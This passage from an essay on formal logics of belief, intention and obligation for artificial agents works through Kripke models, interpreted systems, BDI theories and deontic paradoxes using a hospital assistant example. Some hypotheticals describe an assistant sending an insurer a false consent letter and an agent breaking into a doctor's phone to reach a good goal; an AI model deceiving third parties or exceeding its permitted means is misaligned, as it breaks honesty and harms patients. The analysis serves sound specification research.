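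This would make the assistant guilty of a deliberate breach. By Wiegel's standard of reasonable foresight, an agent that "knows" every consequence of its rules and data could never be excused for missing one. It could not be careless either, because carelessness means failing to work something out, and this agent already knows everything that follows from its rules and data.

The insurer also becomes logically omniscient. If it intercepts an encrypted message whose contents follow mathematically from the message and the public key, it knows the contents. The privacy rule would therefore forbid sending encrypted records over any network that the insurer can read. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella note that security work may require reasoning about adversaries who cannot factor large numbers. Such adversaries cannot be logically omniscient.

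One response is to keep the operator but interpret it differently. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* treats K_i as implicit knowledge, meaning whatever follows from the agent's information, and uses a second operator, X_i, for explicit knowledge, meaning what the agent can compute. Implicit knowledge is a safe, if strict, measure of what a table might reveal to the insurer, but a poor measure of what the assistant did on purpose.

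### Ways to limit belief

Several approaches define explicit knowledge or belief directly. Halpern and Pucella compare the first four in this table:

| Approach | The agent explicitly knows or believes φ if | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | φ is on a list of sentences for the current world | The list obeys no laws unless the designer imposes them |
| Awareness | φ is true at every accessible world, and the agent is aware of φ | The designer must supply the set of sentences the agent is aware of |
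| Algorithmic knowledge | The agent's algorithm answers "yes" to φ | The designer must describe the algorithm to say what the agent knows |
| Impossible worlds | φ is true at every accessible world, including some that break the laws of logic | The designer must list the true sentences at each impossible world |
| Limited belief | The agent can derive φ with a fixed amount of reasoning | The agent misses some valid conclusions |

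The first four can represent an agent that knows any finite set of sentences and nothing else. For awareness, the proof uses a model with a single world from which no world is accessible. Every sentence is then trivially true at all accessible worlds, so the agent knows exactly the sentences in its awareness set. It might know "the potassium is high and the rib is cracked" without knowing that the potassium is high.

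Halpern and Pucella prove that this flexibility leaves no axiom about knowledge valid, not even K or T, so only the laws of propositional logic hold. If at least one world must be accessible, an agent in the awareness version cannot explicitly know both φ and ¬φ. But a designer who wants to prove that the assistant will draw a simple conclusion must still specify that ability separately.

Awareness works best when the agent lacks a concept. An assistant that has never encountered a new drug has no explicit knowledge about it, including the knowledge that it is ignorant. Axiom 5 should therefore fail, and in the logic of *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) it does fail for explicit knowledge, while T and 4 hold. The drug table is a different problem. The assistant understands "this patient has HIV" perfectly well and has simply not done the equations.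 To deny it that knowledge, the designer has to remove the sentence from the awareness set because the assistant has not computed it. Awareness has then turned into algorithmic knowledge under another name. (*Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* notes that algorithmic knowledge is formally a case of awareness if the algorithm makes no mistakes.)

Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, sees a similar shift in the philosophical literature. He argues that Hintikka's two responses to omniscience fail, and that a third, Max Cresswell's, once repaired, becomes a theory of belief as a relation to sentences, a kind of theory that defenders of possible worlds often criticise.

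Logics of limited belief restrict how much reasoning an agent does. *A Reasoning System for a First-Order Logic of Limited Belief* (Schwering, 2017) builds on a proposal by Liu, Lakemeyer and Levesque that sorts beliefs into levels. Suppose an agent has been told that Sally's father is Frank or Fred, and that Sally's father is rich. At level 0 it believes both statements but does not yet believe that Frank or Fred is rich. At level 1 it can consider the possible fathers one by one. If the father is Frank, then Frank is rich, and if he is Fred, then Fred is rich. Any other father would contradict the first statement, so the agent concludes that Frank or Fred is rich. Each further level allows one more split into cases.

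Schwering's logic is decidable even with quantifiers, and tractable without them. It achieves this by being incomplete, so at any given level the agent misses some valid conclusions. He tested the system on Sudoku and Minesweeper and found that low levels were often enough to do well, though hospital records are less orderly than puzzles. The level at which the agent reaches a conclusion also depends on how its information is worded. If somebody had told the agent outright that Frank or Fred is rich, it would have believed this at level 0.

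Levels still seem the most useful of these repairs for judging conduct, because they come in degrees and so allow a cutoff, though where to set it is a moral question. A hospital could treat a breach as careless if the assistant would have foreseen it at level 1, and excuse one that it could have foreseen only at level 9.

### What makes B_i φ true of a program?

In a Kripke model, the designer decides which worlds are accessible. The logic provides no method for finding the accessibility relation that represents an existing program's beliefs, so two engineers could inspect the same assistant, choose different relations and have no way to determine which is correct.

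Wooldridge (2000), in *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency*, calls a theory computationally grounded if it can be interpreted in terms of a concrete computational model. He argues that a theory must be grounded before we can claim that it expresses properties of real multi-agent systems. Lomuscio and Sergot, in *Deontic Interpreted Systems*, explain that this is hard to achieve because the most respected theories of belief, intention and obligation for artificial agents took their semantics from philosophical logic, and their Kripke models have no clear correspondence with the states of a computing system.

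Knowledge is the exception, thanks to interpreted systems, which Halpern and Moses introduced. Each component of the system has a local state, consisting of all the information available to it, such as its variables and its message history. A global state combines the local states of all the components with a state of the environment. The designer lists the global states that can occur, and the definition of knowledge is:

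The formula K_i φ, read "agent i knows φ", is true at a global state g if and only if φ is true at every possible global state in which i has the same local state as in g.

Take an assistant and a doctor's terminal, and ignore the environment. The assistant's local state is "not sent", "sent" or "acknowledged". The terminal's is "empty" or "result received". The terminal can receive a result only after the assistant sends it, and it acknowledges only what it receives, which leaves four possible global states. Let p be "the result has reached the terminal":

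| Global state | Assistant | Terminal | p | Assistant knows p | Terminal knows p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | not sent | empty | false | no | no |
| g2 | sent | empty | false | no | no |
| g3 | sent | result received | true | no | yes |
| g4 | acknowledged | result received | true | yes | yes |

At g3 the result has arrived, but the assistant's local state is the same as at g2, where the result has not arrived. The assistant therefore does not know p until it receives the acknowledgement. At g4 the assistant knows p, but the terminal does not know that the assistant knows p, because the terminal's local state is the same at g3 and g4. The terminal would know this if it received a second acknowledgement, sent by the assistant.

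Having the same local state is an equivalence relation, so this definition validates all the axioms of S5, including those for introspection. At g2, for example, the assistant knows that it does not know p, because it lacks that knowledge at both states where its local state is "sent". The program needs no module for reflecting on itself, because the designer attributes the knowledge to it. The definition still implies logical omniscience, so it describes implicit knowledge.

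The attribution of knowledge also depends on which global states the designer has listed. Suppose the hospital installs an automatic reply that acknowledges messages even if the terminal is down. A fifth state becomes possible, with the assistant at "acknowledged" and the terminal at "empty". The assistant no longer knows p at g4, although nobody has changed its code or data.

Belief needs something more, because the assistant must be able to be wrong. One option is to consider only the states in which the network works, which excludes g2. The assistant then believes φ if φ is true at every remaining state that shares its local state. At g2 its state is "sent", the only remaining match is g3, and p is true there. So at g2 the assistant falsely believes that the result has arrived, just as when the message bounced. This relation satisfies KD45, because every local state still has at least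 one match. (Lomuscio and Sergot define a similar operator for what an agent would know if other agents were working correctly.)

These arrows come from program states, but the designer chose which states to exclude. If the program keeps resending the message until an acknowledgement arrives, its behaviour hardly suggests that it believes the result is already there. A definition of belief that took behaviour into account would also have to consider what the assistant is trying to achieve, which brings in intention.

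### Agents built on language models

Beliefs are easier to identify in the older kind of artificial agent, the knowledge-based system. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes the two services of such a system. "Tell" adds a statement to an explicit store, and "Ask" derives an answer from the stored facts and rules. An engineer can say that the agent believes φ if φ is in the store or the system derives it, and can check this by inspecting the system.

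Bădică and colleagues argue that a large language model has no proper Tell service. Its knowledge is implicit in the weights of a neural network trained to predict text. If a user types that Google has a new chief executive, the model can use this claim for the rest of the session, but its weights do not change, so the next user gets no benefit. Retraining could change the weights, but it is expensive and would not alter only that one fact. Bădică and colleagues base their argument on how the systems work and did not test whether any model has states that behave like beliefs.

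The interpreted-systems definition still applies in principle. The local state of a language model in use consists of its weights and its context (the text in front of it). The model knows φ if φ is true in every possible global state with those weights and that context. For the assistant and the terminal, the designer could list the global states in four lines. For a language model, the list would have to include every possible state of the world in which training would have produced the same weights, and nobody knows how to write such a list. Even with the list, the definition would only determine what follows from the model's information, and the model might still give the wrong answer when asked.

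The example of the chief executive also raises the question of what the subscript in B_i refers to. Suppose a patient tells the assistant in one conversation that she withdraws her consent to share data with the insurer, and the same model has no record of this in another conversation. If i is the model, it seems both to have the belief and to lack it. A better choice for i is the whole agent, including any memory outside the model. Bădică and colleagues describe agents that keep records of past experience and retrieve documents from external stores. A hospital could put the withdrawal of consent in such a store, where the agent can retrieve it in every conversation.

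Storing an entry does not by itself make it an agent's belief. If the store records a patient's withdrawal of consent, but the model writes to the insurer that the patient consents, this satisfies the simple formula for lying only if the stored entry counts as the agent's belief. Bădică and colleagues describe the model's answers as probabilistic pattern-matching, which can produce plausible falsehoods. If the model never retrieved the entry, its statement was an error, however serious, rather than a lie.

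Other measures of belief also have limits. An engineer could ask the model whether the patient consents, but the answer may depend on the wording, and the model violates axiom D if its answers affirm both that she consents and that she does not. The engineer could also train a classifier to detect the withdrawal of consent in the network's internal activity. If the classifier succeeded, it would show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it when writing to the insurer. To test that, the engineer would have to change the internal activity and see whether the letter changes too.

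A designer who only wants to keep the assistant honest about consent can avoid the question. The rule Say_ij φ → B_i φ becomes "tell nobody that a patient consents unless the store records it", and a separate program can check each outgoing message against the store. This check would stop the false letter but would not show the hospital whether the letter was a lie or an error.

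## Intention: commitment, side effects and when to give up

On the usual definition, the assistant's false letter to the insurer was a lie only if the assistant believed that the patient had withdrawn her consent and also intended the insurer to believe the letter. The truth clause for I_i does not specify how the worlds accessible for intention relate to those the agent believes possible. Most logics of intention base this relation on Michael Bratman's book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which describes what intentions do for an agent with limited time to think.

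### What intentions do

Suppose that at noon the assistant forms the intention to get a blood result to the doctor before her evening round. On Bratman's account, this intention has three roles:

- It sets a problem for planning. The assistant has to find a way to reach the doctor in time.
- It rules out incompatible intentions. The assistant cannot also decide to shut down the message server until midnight.
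- It makes the assistant track its success. If the message bounces, the assistant tries again.

A desire has none of these roles. The assistant can go on wanting both to forward every result at once and to keep the doctor's inbox short. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) explains that for Bratman a desire is only a potential influence on action, whereas an intention controls it. Intentions also resist reconsideration, which saves time. For example, someone who has decided to drive to Amsterdam no longer needs to study the train timetable.

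Bratman's roles also distinguish intending an outcome from predicting it. Suppose the assistant sends the insurer an invoice for insulin and predicts that the insurer will infer that the patient has diabetes. If the insurer misses the clue, an assistant that intended the inference would look for another way to reveal the diagnosis, while one that only predicted it would have no reason to do anything.

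### Intention as a persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990) gave the first influential formal theory of intention in *Intention is choice with commitment*. They meant its principles to serve as specifications for artificial agents. The agents themselves need not reason in this logic, as Creel (2005) stresses in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, a master's thesis on the theory. Cohen and Levesque define intention in terms of belief, goals, time and action, even though Bratman had argued that intention does not reduce to belief and desire.

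In their models, each possible world is a complete course of events, with one past and one future. Belief obeys KD45. The agent chooses some of the worlds compatible with its beliefs, and G_i φ (agent i has the goal that φ) is true if φ is true in all the chosen worlds. Every chosen world is compatible with the agent's beliefs, so whatever the agent believes is also one of its goals. If the assistant believes that the doctor will go home at six, then her going home at six is one of its goals. This is an odd use of the word "goal", and G_i φ is closer to "the agent accepts φ as part of what it has chosen".

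A persistent goal is more demanding. Let "Later φ" mean that φ is false now but will be true at some time, and let "Never φ" mean that φ is false now and always will be. "Before(α, β)" means that if β ever becomes true, α becomes true first. Agent i has the persistent goal that φ, written PG_i φ, if:

G_i Later φ ∧ B_i ¬φ ∧ Before(B_i φ ∨ B_i Never φ, ¬G_i Later φ)

1. G_i Later φ means that φ becomes true in every future the agent has chosen.
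2. B_i ¬φ means that the agent believes φ is not true yet. Nobody can therefore have a persistent goal of keeping things as they are. If the patient's record is already private, the assistant cannot have the persistent goal that it be private, which is awkward for a theory that has to cover the privacy rule.
3. The Before clause means that the agent does not drop the goal until it believes that φ is true or that φ never will be.

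Clause 3 only forbids giving up too early, but the link between goals and beliefs makes the agent give up in time. If the assistant believes that the doctor has the result, she has it in every chosen world, so "Later φ" is false there and the assistant no longer has the goal. The same happens if it believes that she will never get the result, because then she gets it in no chosen world.

An intention to perform an action a is a persistent goal to have done a knowingly:

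PG_i Done(B_i Happens(a)?; a)

The question mark turns a sentence into a test, a step that takes no time and succeeds only if the sentence is true. The agent's goal is therefore to have done a immediately after believing that it was about to do a. If a software fault empties the queue and sends the doctor's message, the assistant has sent the message but has not carried out its intention to send it.

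Agents can also intend outcomes. In Meyer and colleagues' simplified version of Cohen and Levesque's definition for this case, agent i intends φ if it has the persistent goal that φ and believes that at some time it will bring φ about by its own action. An agent that intends φ therefore believes that φ is false. This affects the definition of lying. If the assistant knows that the insurer already believes the patient is healthy, it cannot intend the insurer to believe this, so on this theory of intention a false confirmation is not a lie.

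### Dropping a goal when its reason disappears

A student comes back to the dormitory late at night without a key and decides to climb over the wall. Then another student arrives and opens the door. Because the first student has not climbed the wall and still could, clause 3 requires him to keep the goal of climbing it.

Cohen and Levesque avoid this by making a persistent goal relative to a background condition q, usually the reason for having the goal. The agent may now also drop the goal once it believes that q no longer holds. The clause becomes:

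Before(B_i φ ∨ B_i Never φ ∨ B_i ¬q, ¬G_i Later φ)

For the student, q is "the door is locked". The condition can also concern another agent's intentions. An assistant fetching X-rays because the surgeon intends to operate may stop once it believes she has changed her mind. Cohen and Levesque base a preliminary account of commitments between agents on such cases.

Unlike the other two beliefs, B_i ¬q permits the agent to drop the goal without forcing it to. The definition also puts no limits on q. If a designer chose a condition that the assistant already believes false, the assistant could drop its "persistent" goal at any moment. Meyer and colleagues note that the general condition makes it hard to prove anything beyond specific cases.

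### Intention as a primitive operator

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, follow Bratman more closely. They give intention its own operator and accessibility relation instead of defining it in terms of belief and goals. They also replace single courses of events with trees that have one past and a branching future.

Multiple trees represent what the assistant does not know, and the branches within each tree represent what it can choose. If it does not know whether the network is working, at least two trees are accessible for belief, one with a working network and one without. Within each tree, one branch starts with sending a message and another with telephoning the doctor. "Opt φ" means that φ eventually becomes true on some future path, and "Inev φ" means that φ eventually becomes true on every future path.

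The relations between belief, goals and intention depend on pruning trees. For each belief world there must be a goal world that consists of some or all of its branches, and for each goal world an intention world that consists of some or all of the goal world's branches. Two axioms follow:

- G_i α → B_i α
- I_i α → G_i α

They hold only for formulas α that contain no claim of inevitability outside the scope of another attitude. If the assistant intends Opt φ, it must believe Opt φ, so it cannot intend what it believes impossible. But it can intend Inev φ while believing only Opt φ, because the intention worlds may leave out the branches on which φ fails.

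This solves the puzzle of Little Nell, a girl in mortal danger. Her rescuer intends to save her and is confident of succeeding, so he believes that she will be safe, concludes that she does not need him, and drops the intention. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, his intention commits him only to believing that there is a path on which she is safe, and that belief gives him no reason to drop the intention.

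Belief obeys KD45 in this logic, and goals and intentions obey K and D. Another axiom requires an agent to attempt any single basic action that it intends to perform now, although the attempt may fail. Meyer and colleagues find this rather strict, since an agent might reasonably postpone the action.

### The dentist

A patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes it will hurt. She does not intend the pain, and a logic of intention should not imply that she does. This distinction also matters in ethics, where the doctrine of double effect relies on it.

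In Cohen and Levesque's theory, the pain is one of the patient's goals, but she need not intend it. Her tooth is filled in every future she has chosen. She believes all of these futures are possible, and the filling hurts in every future she believes possible. The pain is therefore a goal in the thin sense of G_i, but it need not be a persistent goal. Suppose that before the appointment she hears of a new anaesthetic and stops believing that the filling will hurt. She can then drop the goal of being in pain, although she believes neither that she has been in pain nor that she never will be. Clause 3 is then false of the pain, so she did not intend it.

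Rao and Georgeff object that this depends on her changing her mind. If she still believes, right up until the dentist has finished, that the filling will hurt, her goal of being in pain can last as long as her goal of having the tooth filled, and she then counts as intending the pain. Whether she intends it today therefore depends on what she will hear tomorrow. Similarly, an engineer could not tell from the assistant's present state whether it intended the insurer to infer the diagnosis from the invoice.

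Rao and Georgeff's own solution adds a world that the patient does not believe possible. A small version of their model has three worlds:

| World | Accessible for | Possible futures |
|---|---|---|
| b | belief | She has the tooth filled and it hurts, or she stays at home |
| g1 | goals and intentions | She has the tooth filled and it hurts |
| g2 | goals and intentions | She has the tooth filled and it does not hurt |

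World g1 is b without the branch on which she stays at home, so b has the required goal world. Not every goal world has to come from a belief world, so g2 is also allowed. The filling always hurts at b, so she believes that it will hurt. The tooth is filled at both g1 and g2, so she intends the filling. The filling does not hurt at g2, so she does not intend the pain, however long she believes it will happen. She can still use this belief in her planning, for instance by taking a strong painkiller.

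The model proves that the patient can intend the filling without intending the pain, but the logic doesn't require this. If we delete g2, her beliefs stay the same and she does intend the pain. The designer therefore has to decide whether an agent intends the side effects it foresees, and the logic provides no rule for deciding.

Neither theory frees intention from logical consequence altogether:

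| Inference | Cohen and Levesque | Rao and Georgeff |
|---|---|---|
| The agent believes φ, so φ is one of its goals | Valid | Blocked |
| It intends φ and believes that φ brings ψ with it, so it intends ψ | Blocked, but can still go through if the belief lasts | Blocked |
| It intends every logical truth | Blocked, since it would have to believe the truth to be false | Valid |
| It intends φ, and ψ follows logically from φ, so it intends ψ | Blocked if it believes ψ is true already | Valid |
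| It intends φ, and ψ is logically equivalent to φ, so it intends ψ | Valid | Valid |

In Rao and Georgeff's logic, intention is closed under logical consequence, so an assistant that intends the doctor to have the result also intends that the doctor or the insurer have it. In *An Integrated Modal Approach to Rational Agents*, van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer think this closure is a bigger problem for motivation than for belief. One can defend it for an artificial agent's beliefs in some restricted situations, but agents do not generally want everything that follows from what they want. This gives some support to Halpern's doubt that possible worlds are suitable for modelling intention.

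Rao and Georgeff mention that a weaker semantics, without necessitation or axiom K, would alleviate the problem. Meyer and colleagues describe such a logic by Su and others, which rules out intended side effects by changing the semantics of goals. The drawback is that an agent with the goal "the message is sent and logged" need not have the goal "the message is sent".

### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

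Rao and Georgeff use one form of axiom to define three types of agent. If i intends Inev φ, then on every path it keeps this intention until a certain condition is true. The types differ in the condition:

| Agent | Keeps the intention until | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | B_i φ | It believes it has succeeded |
| Single-minded | B_i φ ∨ ¬B_i Opt φ | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes that it can |
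| Open-minded | B_i φ ∨ ¬G_i Opt φ | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal |

A blind assistant sounds merely stubborn, but the other axioms make it stranger than that. Suppose the doctor has left the hospital and closed her account:

1. While the assistant intends Inev φ, it also intends Opt φ, because whatever happens on every path happens on some path.
2. So it believes Opt φ, by the axioms that link intentions to goals and goals to beliefs.
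3. The blind axiom preserves the intention until the assistant believes φ. Until then, it goes on believing that it can reach the doctor.
4. Another of Rao and Georgeff's axioms requires every intention to end eventually.
5. So the assistant will eventually believe that the doctor has the result.

The blind assistant therefore cannot learn that it has failed. A designer who wants an assistant to persist when success is unlikely should not use this axiom. A single-minded assistant can recognise that the doctor is unreachable and must then drop the intention.

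Open-minded commitment seems too weak for the duty to inform the doctor, because the assistant could drop the intention merely by ceasing to have the goal, even though the duty remained. Rao and Georgeff also suggest mixing strategies, for instance an agent that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about the means. A hospital would probably want the reverse, an assistant that holds on to the end of informing the doctor but switches freely between messages, telephone calls and a note to the ward.

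### Singh's objections

Munindar Singh criticised Cohen and Levesque's theory in several papers in the early 1990s. In *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, he objects that their definition of commitment does not properly relate commitment to the rationality of agents with limited resources. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger answer three further objections in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*.

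One concerns a theorem that persistent goals come true. Suppose the assistant has the persistent goal that the doctor has the result, and is never wrong when it believes that she has it:

1. The assistant will not keep the goal for ever. (Cohen and Levesque assume this of all agents.)
2. Before it drops the goal, it believes either that the doctor has the result or that she never will. (This is clause 3.)
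3. It never comes to believe that she never will. (This is a condition of the theorem.)
4. So it comes to believe that she has the result, and it is right.

The assistant never sends a message in this argument. If φ were "the patient recovers", the patient would recover because the assistant had the right attitude. The mistake is in combining steps 1 and 3, since an agent that does nothing may have to keep an unfulfilled goal forever. Rao and Georgeff prove a similar theorem and admit that it holds whether or not the agent acts intentionally. They add another theorem for agents that perform only intentional actions and keep their beliefs about success while performing them.

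Singh's second objection is that, on this account, an agent cannot intend to do the same thing twice in a row. After the assistant knowingly rings an alarm, it believes that it has just done so. Clause 2 then rules out a persistent goal of having done so, so the assistant cannot intend to ring the alarm again.

The third objection concerns agents with several intentions. Suppose the assistant intends to check a patient's allergies and then message the pharmacy, and also to read a scan and then message the surgeon. It starts the first task, reads the scan while it waits, and later sends both messages. An intended sequence of actions counts as done only if the agent believed at the start that exactly this sequence was about to happen. The assistant has therefore finished both tasks but fulfilled neither intention, unless it knew in advance how it would interleave the steps.

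### Two repairs

Creel and colleagues tie each intention to an expected outcome. An assistant that rings the alarm again intends to warn the people now within earshot, which the first ring did not do. This repair works particularly well for a bounced message, because sending it did not have the expected outcome, so the assistant can intend to send it again.

They also distinguish weak intentions from strong ones. An agent weakly intends φ if it has the persistent goal of having done something that brings φ about, even if it does not yet know what that will be. A strong intention adds the belief that a particular sequence of actions, which is about to happen, will succeed. The assistant can have many weak intentions at once and work out the order as it goes. To block the theorem about wishes that come true, Creel and colleagues assume that a committed agent does not put things off for ever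 but eventually forms a strong intention, unless it first comes to believe φ is impossible.

That assumption is a requirement that the designer has to make sure the program meets. Creel and colleagues also concede that their theory still has the whole problem of logical omniscience and some of the problem of side effects.

In *C&L intention revisited*, Herzig and Longin (2004) simplify the logic, give it a complete set of axioms and change the first two clauses. In clause 2 they replace B_i ¬φ with ¬B_i φ. An assistant that has no belief about whether the doctor has the result can then have the goal of getting it to her, which the original clause forbids. In clause 1 they require the agent to have the goal that it will believe φ, because otherwise the agent might never be able to stop pursuing φ.

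This second change rules out some useful goals. Suppose the doctor's terminal never sends acknowledgements, and the assistant believes that it will never find out whether the result has arrived. Then it never believes φ in any chosen world, so on Herzig and Longin's definition it cannot have the goal that the doctor gets the result. A hospital would surely want the assistant to try to deliver the result anyway. The designer could instead specify a goal that the assistant can check, such as having sent the message through every available channel.

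Herzig and Longin also reject a definition by Sadek and Bretier that commits an agent to every means it believes would work. During a rail strike, such an agent might have to steal a car to keep its intention of spending a weekend in Paris. Under this definition, an assistant that intended to inform the doctor would be committed to breaking into her private telephone if it believed that would work. An agent needs limits on the means it uses even when its end is good, and none of these definitions of intention provides them.

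### KARO

Van der Hoek and colleagues' theory, KARO (knowledge, abilities, results and opportunities), treats action as more basic than intention. An assistant with a messaging module has the ability to send a message, but it lacks the opportunity while the network is down. The assistant "can" achieve φ by doing a if it knows that it has both the ability and the opportunity to do a, and that φ would result.

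Meyer and colleagues define a goal as something the agent desires and can realise but that is not yet true. The agent possibly intends to achieve φ by doing an action a if it can do so and knows that φ is one of its goals. Committing is a separate action that puts a on the agent's agenda. The agent cannot remove a from the agenda while it still possibly intends a for some purpose. Commitment therefore persists without any formula about the infinite future, which is why Meyer and colleagues consider it easier to compute.

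"Can" is a demanding condition, however. If the network sometimes loses messages, the assistant does not know that sending one will inform the doctor, so it cannot intend to inform her this way. It can commit to sending the message only if sending it is itself one of the assistant's goals, or if the assistant knows that the message will achieve another of its goals.

### From BDI logics to BDI programs

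Programmers have also built languages around beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, distinguish the philosophical, logical and programming sides of BDI. They describe the programs as conforming to the logic, but their account of how the programs work suggests that they conform only loosely. A typical BDI program repeatedly updates its beliefs from its sensors, generates desires and filters out unrealistic ones. The remaining desires become intentions, which the program usually pursues by executing a plan that a programmer wrote in advance.

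An intention in such a program is therefore an entry in a data structure and is not defined by accessible worlds. This avoids the dentist problem, because a program executing the plan "have the tooth filled" has no entry for the pain. It also avoids closure under logical consequence. But the program may not have foreseen the pain either, and a moral agent should take into account harm that it foresees but does not intend.

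Commitment is harder to carry over into a programming language. AgentSpeak, a well-known BDI language, lets an agent drop a whole intention when a plan fails, whereas a single-minded agent would look for another way. Meyer and colleagues report that Koen Hindriks and others found an almost perfect match between the programming language GOAL and Cohen and Levesque's logic. The main difference is that GOAL cannot express the persistence that turns a goal into an intention in Cohen and Levesque's theory, so a designer who specifies persistence has to verify it separately.

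Bratman's first role of intention is also reduced when the plans are fixed in advance, because the agent only has to select one. The logics handle this role little better. Cohen and Levesque claim to capture all three roles, but Meyer and colleagues point out that their theory has no account of how an agent refines an intention, for example from going to Paris in the spring to catching the seven o'clock train. Rao and Georgeff leave the formation of intentions to other work.

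Machine learning can fill some of these gaps, for example by generating options that no programmer wrote down. Agiollo and Omicini surveyed ways to combine it with BDI agents. They share a worry of Alessandro Ricci and others that developers who build agents on language models increasingly fail to treat beliefs, goals and intentions as separate components. If the assistant is a BDI program, an engineer investigating the false letter to the insurer can check whether it was executing a plan to make the insurer believe that the patient consented. There may be no record of such a plan to check if the assistant is only a language model with access to email.

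## Obligation: the standard logic, its paradoxes and its repairs

An agent with a good goal may still choose bad means, such as hacking into the doctor's private phone to tell her about a blood result. A logic of intention does not forbid this, so the designer also needs the obligation operator O. The usual starting point is standard deontic logic, or KD. Logicians have proposed many alternatives to it, largely in response to Alf Ross's paradox of 1941 and Roderick Chisholm's of 1963.

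### Duties and constraints

In KD, Oφ is true at a world if φ is true at every ideal world accessible from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes these as the worlds where nobody violates any obligation that holds at the starting world. Axiom D guarantees at least one such world. Axiom T would make every world ideal by its own standards, so every duty would be fulfilled. Ernst Mally's 1926 system had a similar fault, because it implied that whatever ought to be so is so.

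Let d be "the assistant discloses the patient's record to the insurer". If the designer writes the prohibition as O¬d, a breach is O¬d ∧ d, which is consistent, so the designer can go on to specify what should happen next. If the designer writes ¬d as an axiom instead, the specification has no model in which the disclosure happens. If a fault then sends the record and d is added to the facts, the specification becomes contradictory and implies every sentence. A hospital should probably both block the disclosure in the program and state the duty in the specification.

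Axiom T has a plausible relative, O(Oφ → φ), which means that duties ought to be fulfilled. KD does not imply it. Suppose that only v is accessible from w and only u from v, and that φ is true at u but not at v. Then v is ideal by the standards of w, although φ is obligatory and false at v. In KD every logical truth is obligatory, so every world has obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats this as a convenience that few logicians defend on its merits.

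### Ross's paradox

Let p be "the assistant informs the doctor" and q "the assistant informs the insurer".

1. Op (the assistant ought to inform the doctor)
2. p → (p ∨ q) (a logical truth)
3. O(p → (p ∨ q)) (from 2, by necessitation)
4. Op → O(p ∨ q) (from 3, by axiom K)
5. O(p ∨ q) (from 1 and 4)

So the assistant ought to inform the doctor or the insurer. It could meet this obligation by informing the insurer, which it must not do.

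Some philosophers consider line 5 harmless. It does not cancel line 1, so an assistant that informs only the insurer still violates its duty to the doctor. It also does not imply that the assistant may inform the insurer. On this view, line 5 sounds wrong only because people who say "inform the doctor or the insurer" usually mean that either is acceptable. Similarly, "The doctor or the insurer has the result" is true but misleading when the speaker knows that the doctor has it.

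I find this convincing as long as the assistant considers all its obligations together. I would find it much less convincing for a program that picked one derived obligation and looked for the easiest way to fulfil it.

Edgar Avendaño-Mejía and Yolanda Torres-Falcón suggest a way to prevent this in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (edited by Liu, Marra and colleagues, 2021). They revive Krister Segerberg's distinction between a norm's validity, which reflects what an authority wants, and its satisfaction, which concerns the effects of following it. An agent that follows the order to inform the doctor also makes "the agent informs the doctor or the insurer" true, but nobody ordered that disjunction. If a program kept a separate list of orders, the list would not include the disjunction.

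### Chisholm's paradox

Let n be "the assistant sends the patient a breach notice". The hospital's rules and one unfortunate fact are:

1. The assistant ought not to disclose the record: O¬d
2. It ought to be that if the assistant does not disclose, it sends no breach notice: O(¬d → ¬n)
3. If the assistant discloses, it ought to send a notice: d → On
4. The assistant discloses: d

Premise 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning it applies because the assistant has violated another obligation. All four premises seem compatible, and data protection rules commonly combine a ban on disclosure with duties that follow a breach. But premises 1 and 2 imply O¬n by axiom K, and premises 3 and 4 imply On, which is inconsistent with O¬n under axiom D.

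Premises 2 and 3 have different forms, since O governs the whole conditional in premise 2 but only its second half in premise 3. The designer could try to rewrite one or both of them:

| Version | Premise 2 | Premise 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | O(¬d → ¬n) | d → On | Contradiction |
| Premise 3 rewritten | O(¬d → ¬n) | O(d → n) | Premise 3 follows from premise 1 |
| Premise 2 rewritten | ¬d → O¬n | d → On | Premise 2 follows from premise 4 |
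| Both rewritten | ¬d → O¬n | O(d → n) | Both are redundant |

O(d → n) is redundant because O¬d already implies it. Weakening O¬d, as in Ross's paradox, gives O(¬d ∨ n), which is equivalent to O(d → n). The same step yields O(d → ¬n), and an obligation that if the assistant discloses the record, it also sells it. The formula therefore gives no guidance after a breach. The rewritten premise 2 is redundant because a material conditional with a false antecedent is true whatever its consequent.

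Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, discuss the first three versions, with a thief in place of the assistant. They prefer to rewrite only premise 2, because p and O(p → q) do not imply Oq. They note that somebody who steals in the actual world is punished in the corresponding ideal world. But by premise 1 he steals nothing there, so he is punished for a theft he did not commit. Likewise, the hospital's premises imply O(¬d ∧ n), so the assistant ought to keep the record private and notify the patient that it has disclosed it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* calls this problem the pragmatic oddity.

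Giving up axiom D does not help much, because the premises still imply both On and O¬n. No world makes both n and ¬n true, so no world is accessible, and every proposition is then both obligatory and forbidden.

### Conditional obligation over ranked worlds

A more promising repair gives conditional obligation its own operator. O(ψ/φ) means that ψ ought to be the case given φ, and it is true if ψ is true at the best of the worlds where φ is true. The unconditional Oψ is true if ψ is true at the best of all worlds. As van der Torre and Tan put it, contrary-to-duty obligations refer to sub-ideal circumstances, and a ranking of worlds can compare these with one another, which a division into ideal and other worlds cannot do.

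Here is a ranking for the hospital:

| World | Assistant discloses | Assistant sends a notice | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | no | no | best |
| v2 | no | yes | second |
| v3 | yes | yes | third |
| v4 | yes | no | worst |

Let v4 be the actual world. All four premises are true:

1. O¬d, because the assistant does not disclose at v1, the best world.
2. O(¬n/¬d), because v1 is also the best world without disclosure, and there is no notice there.
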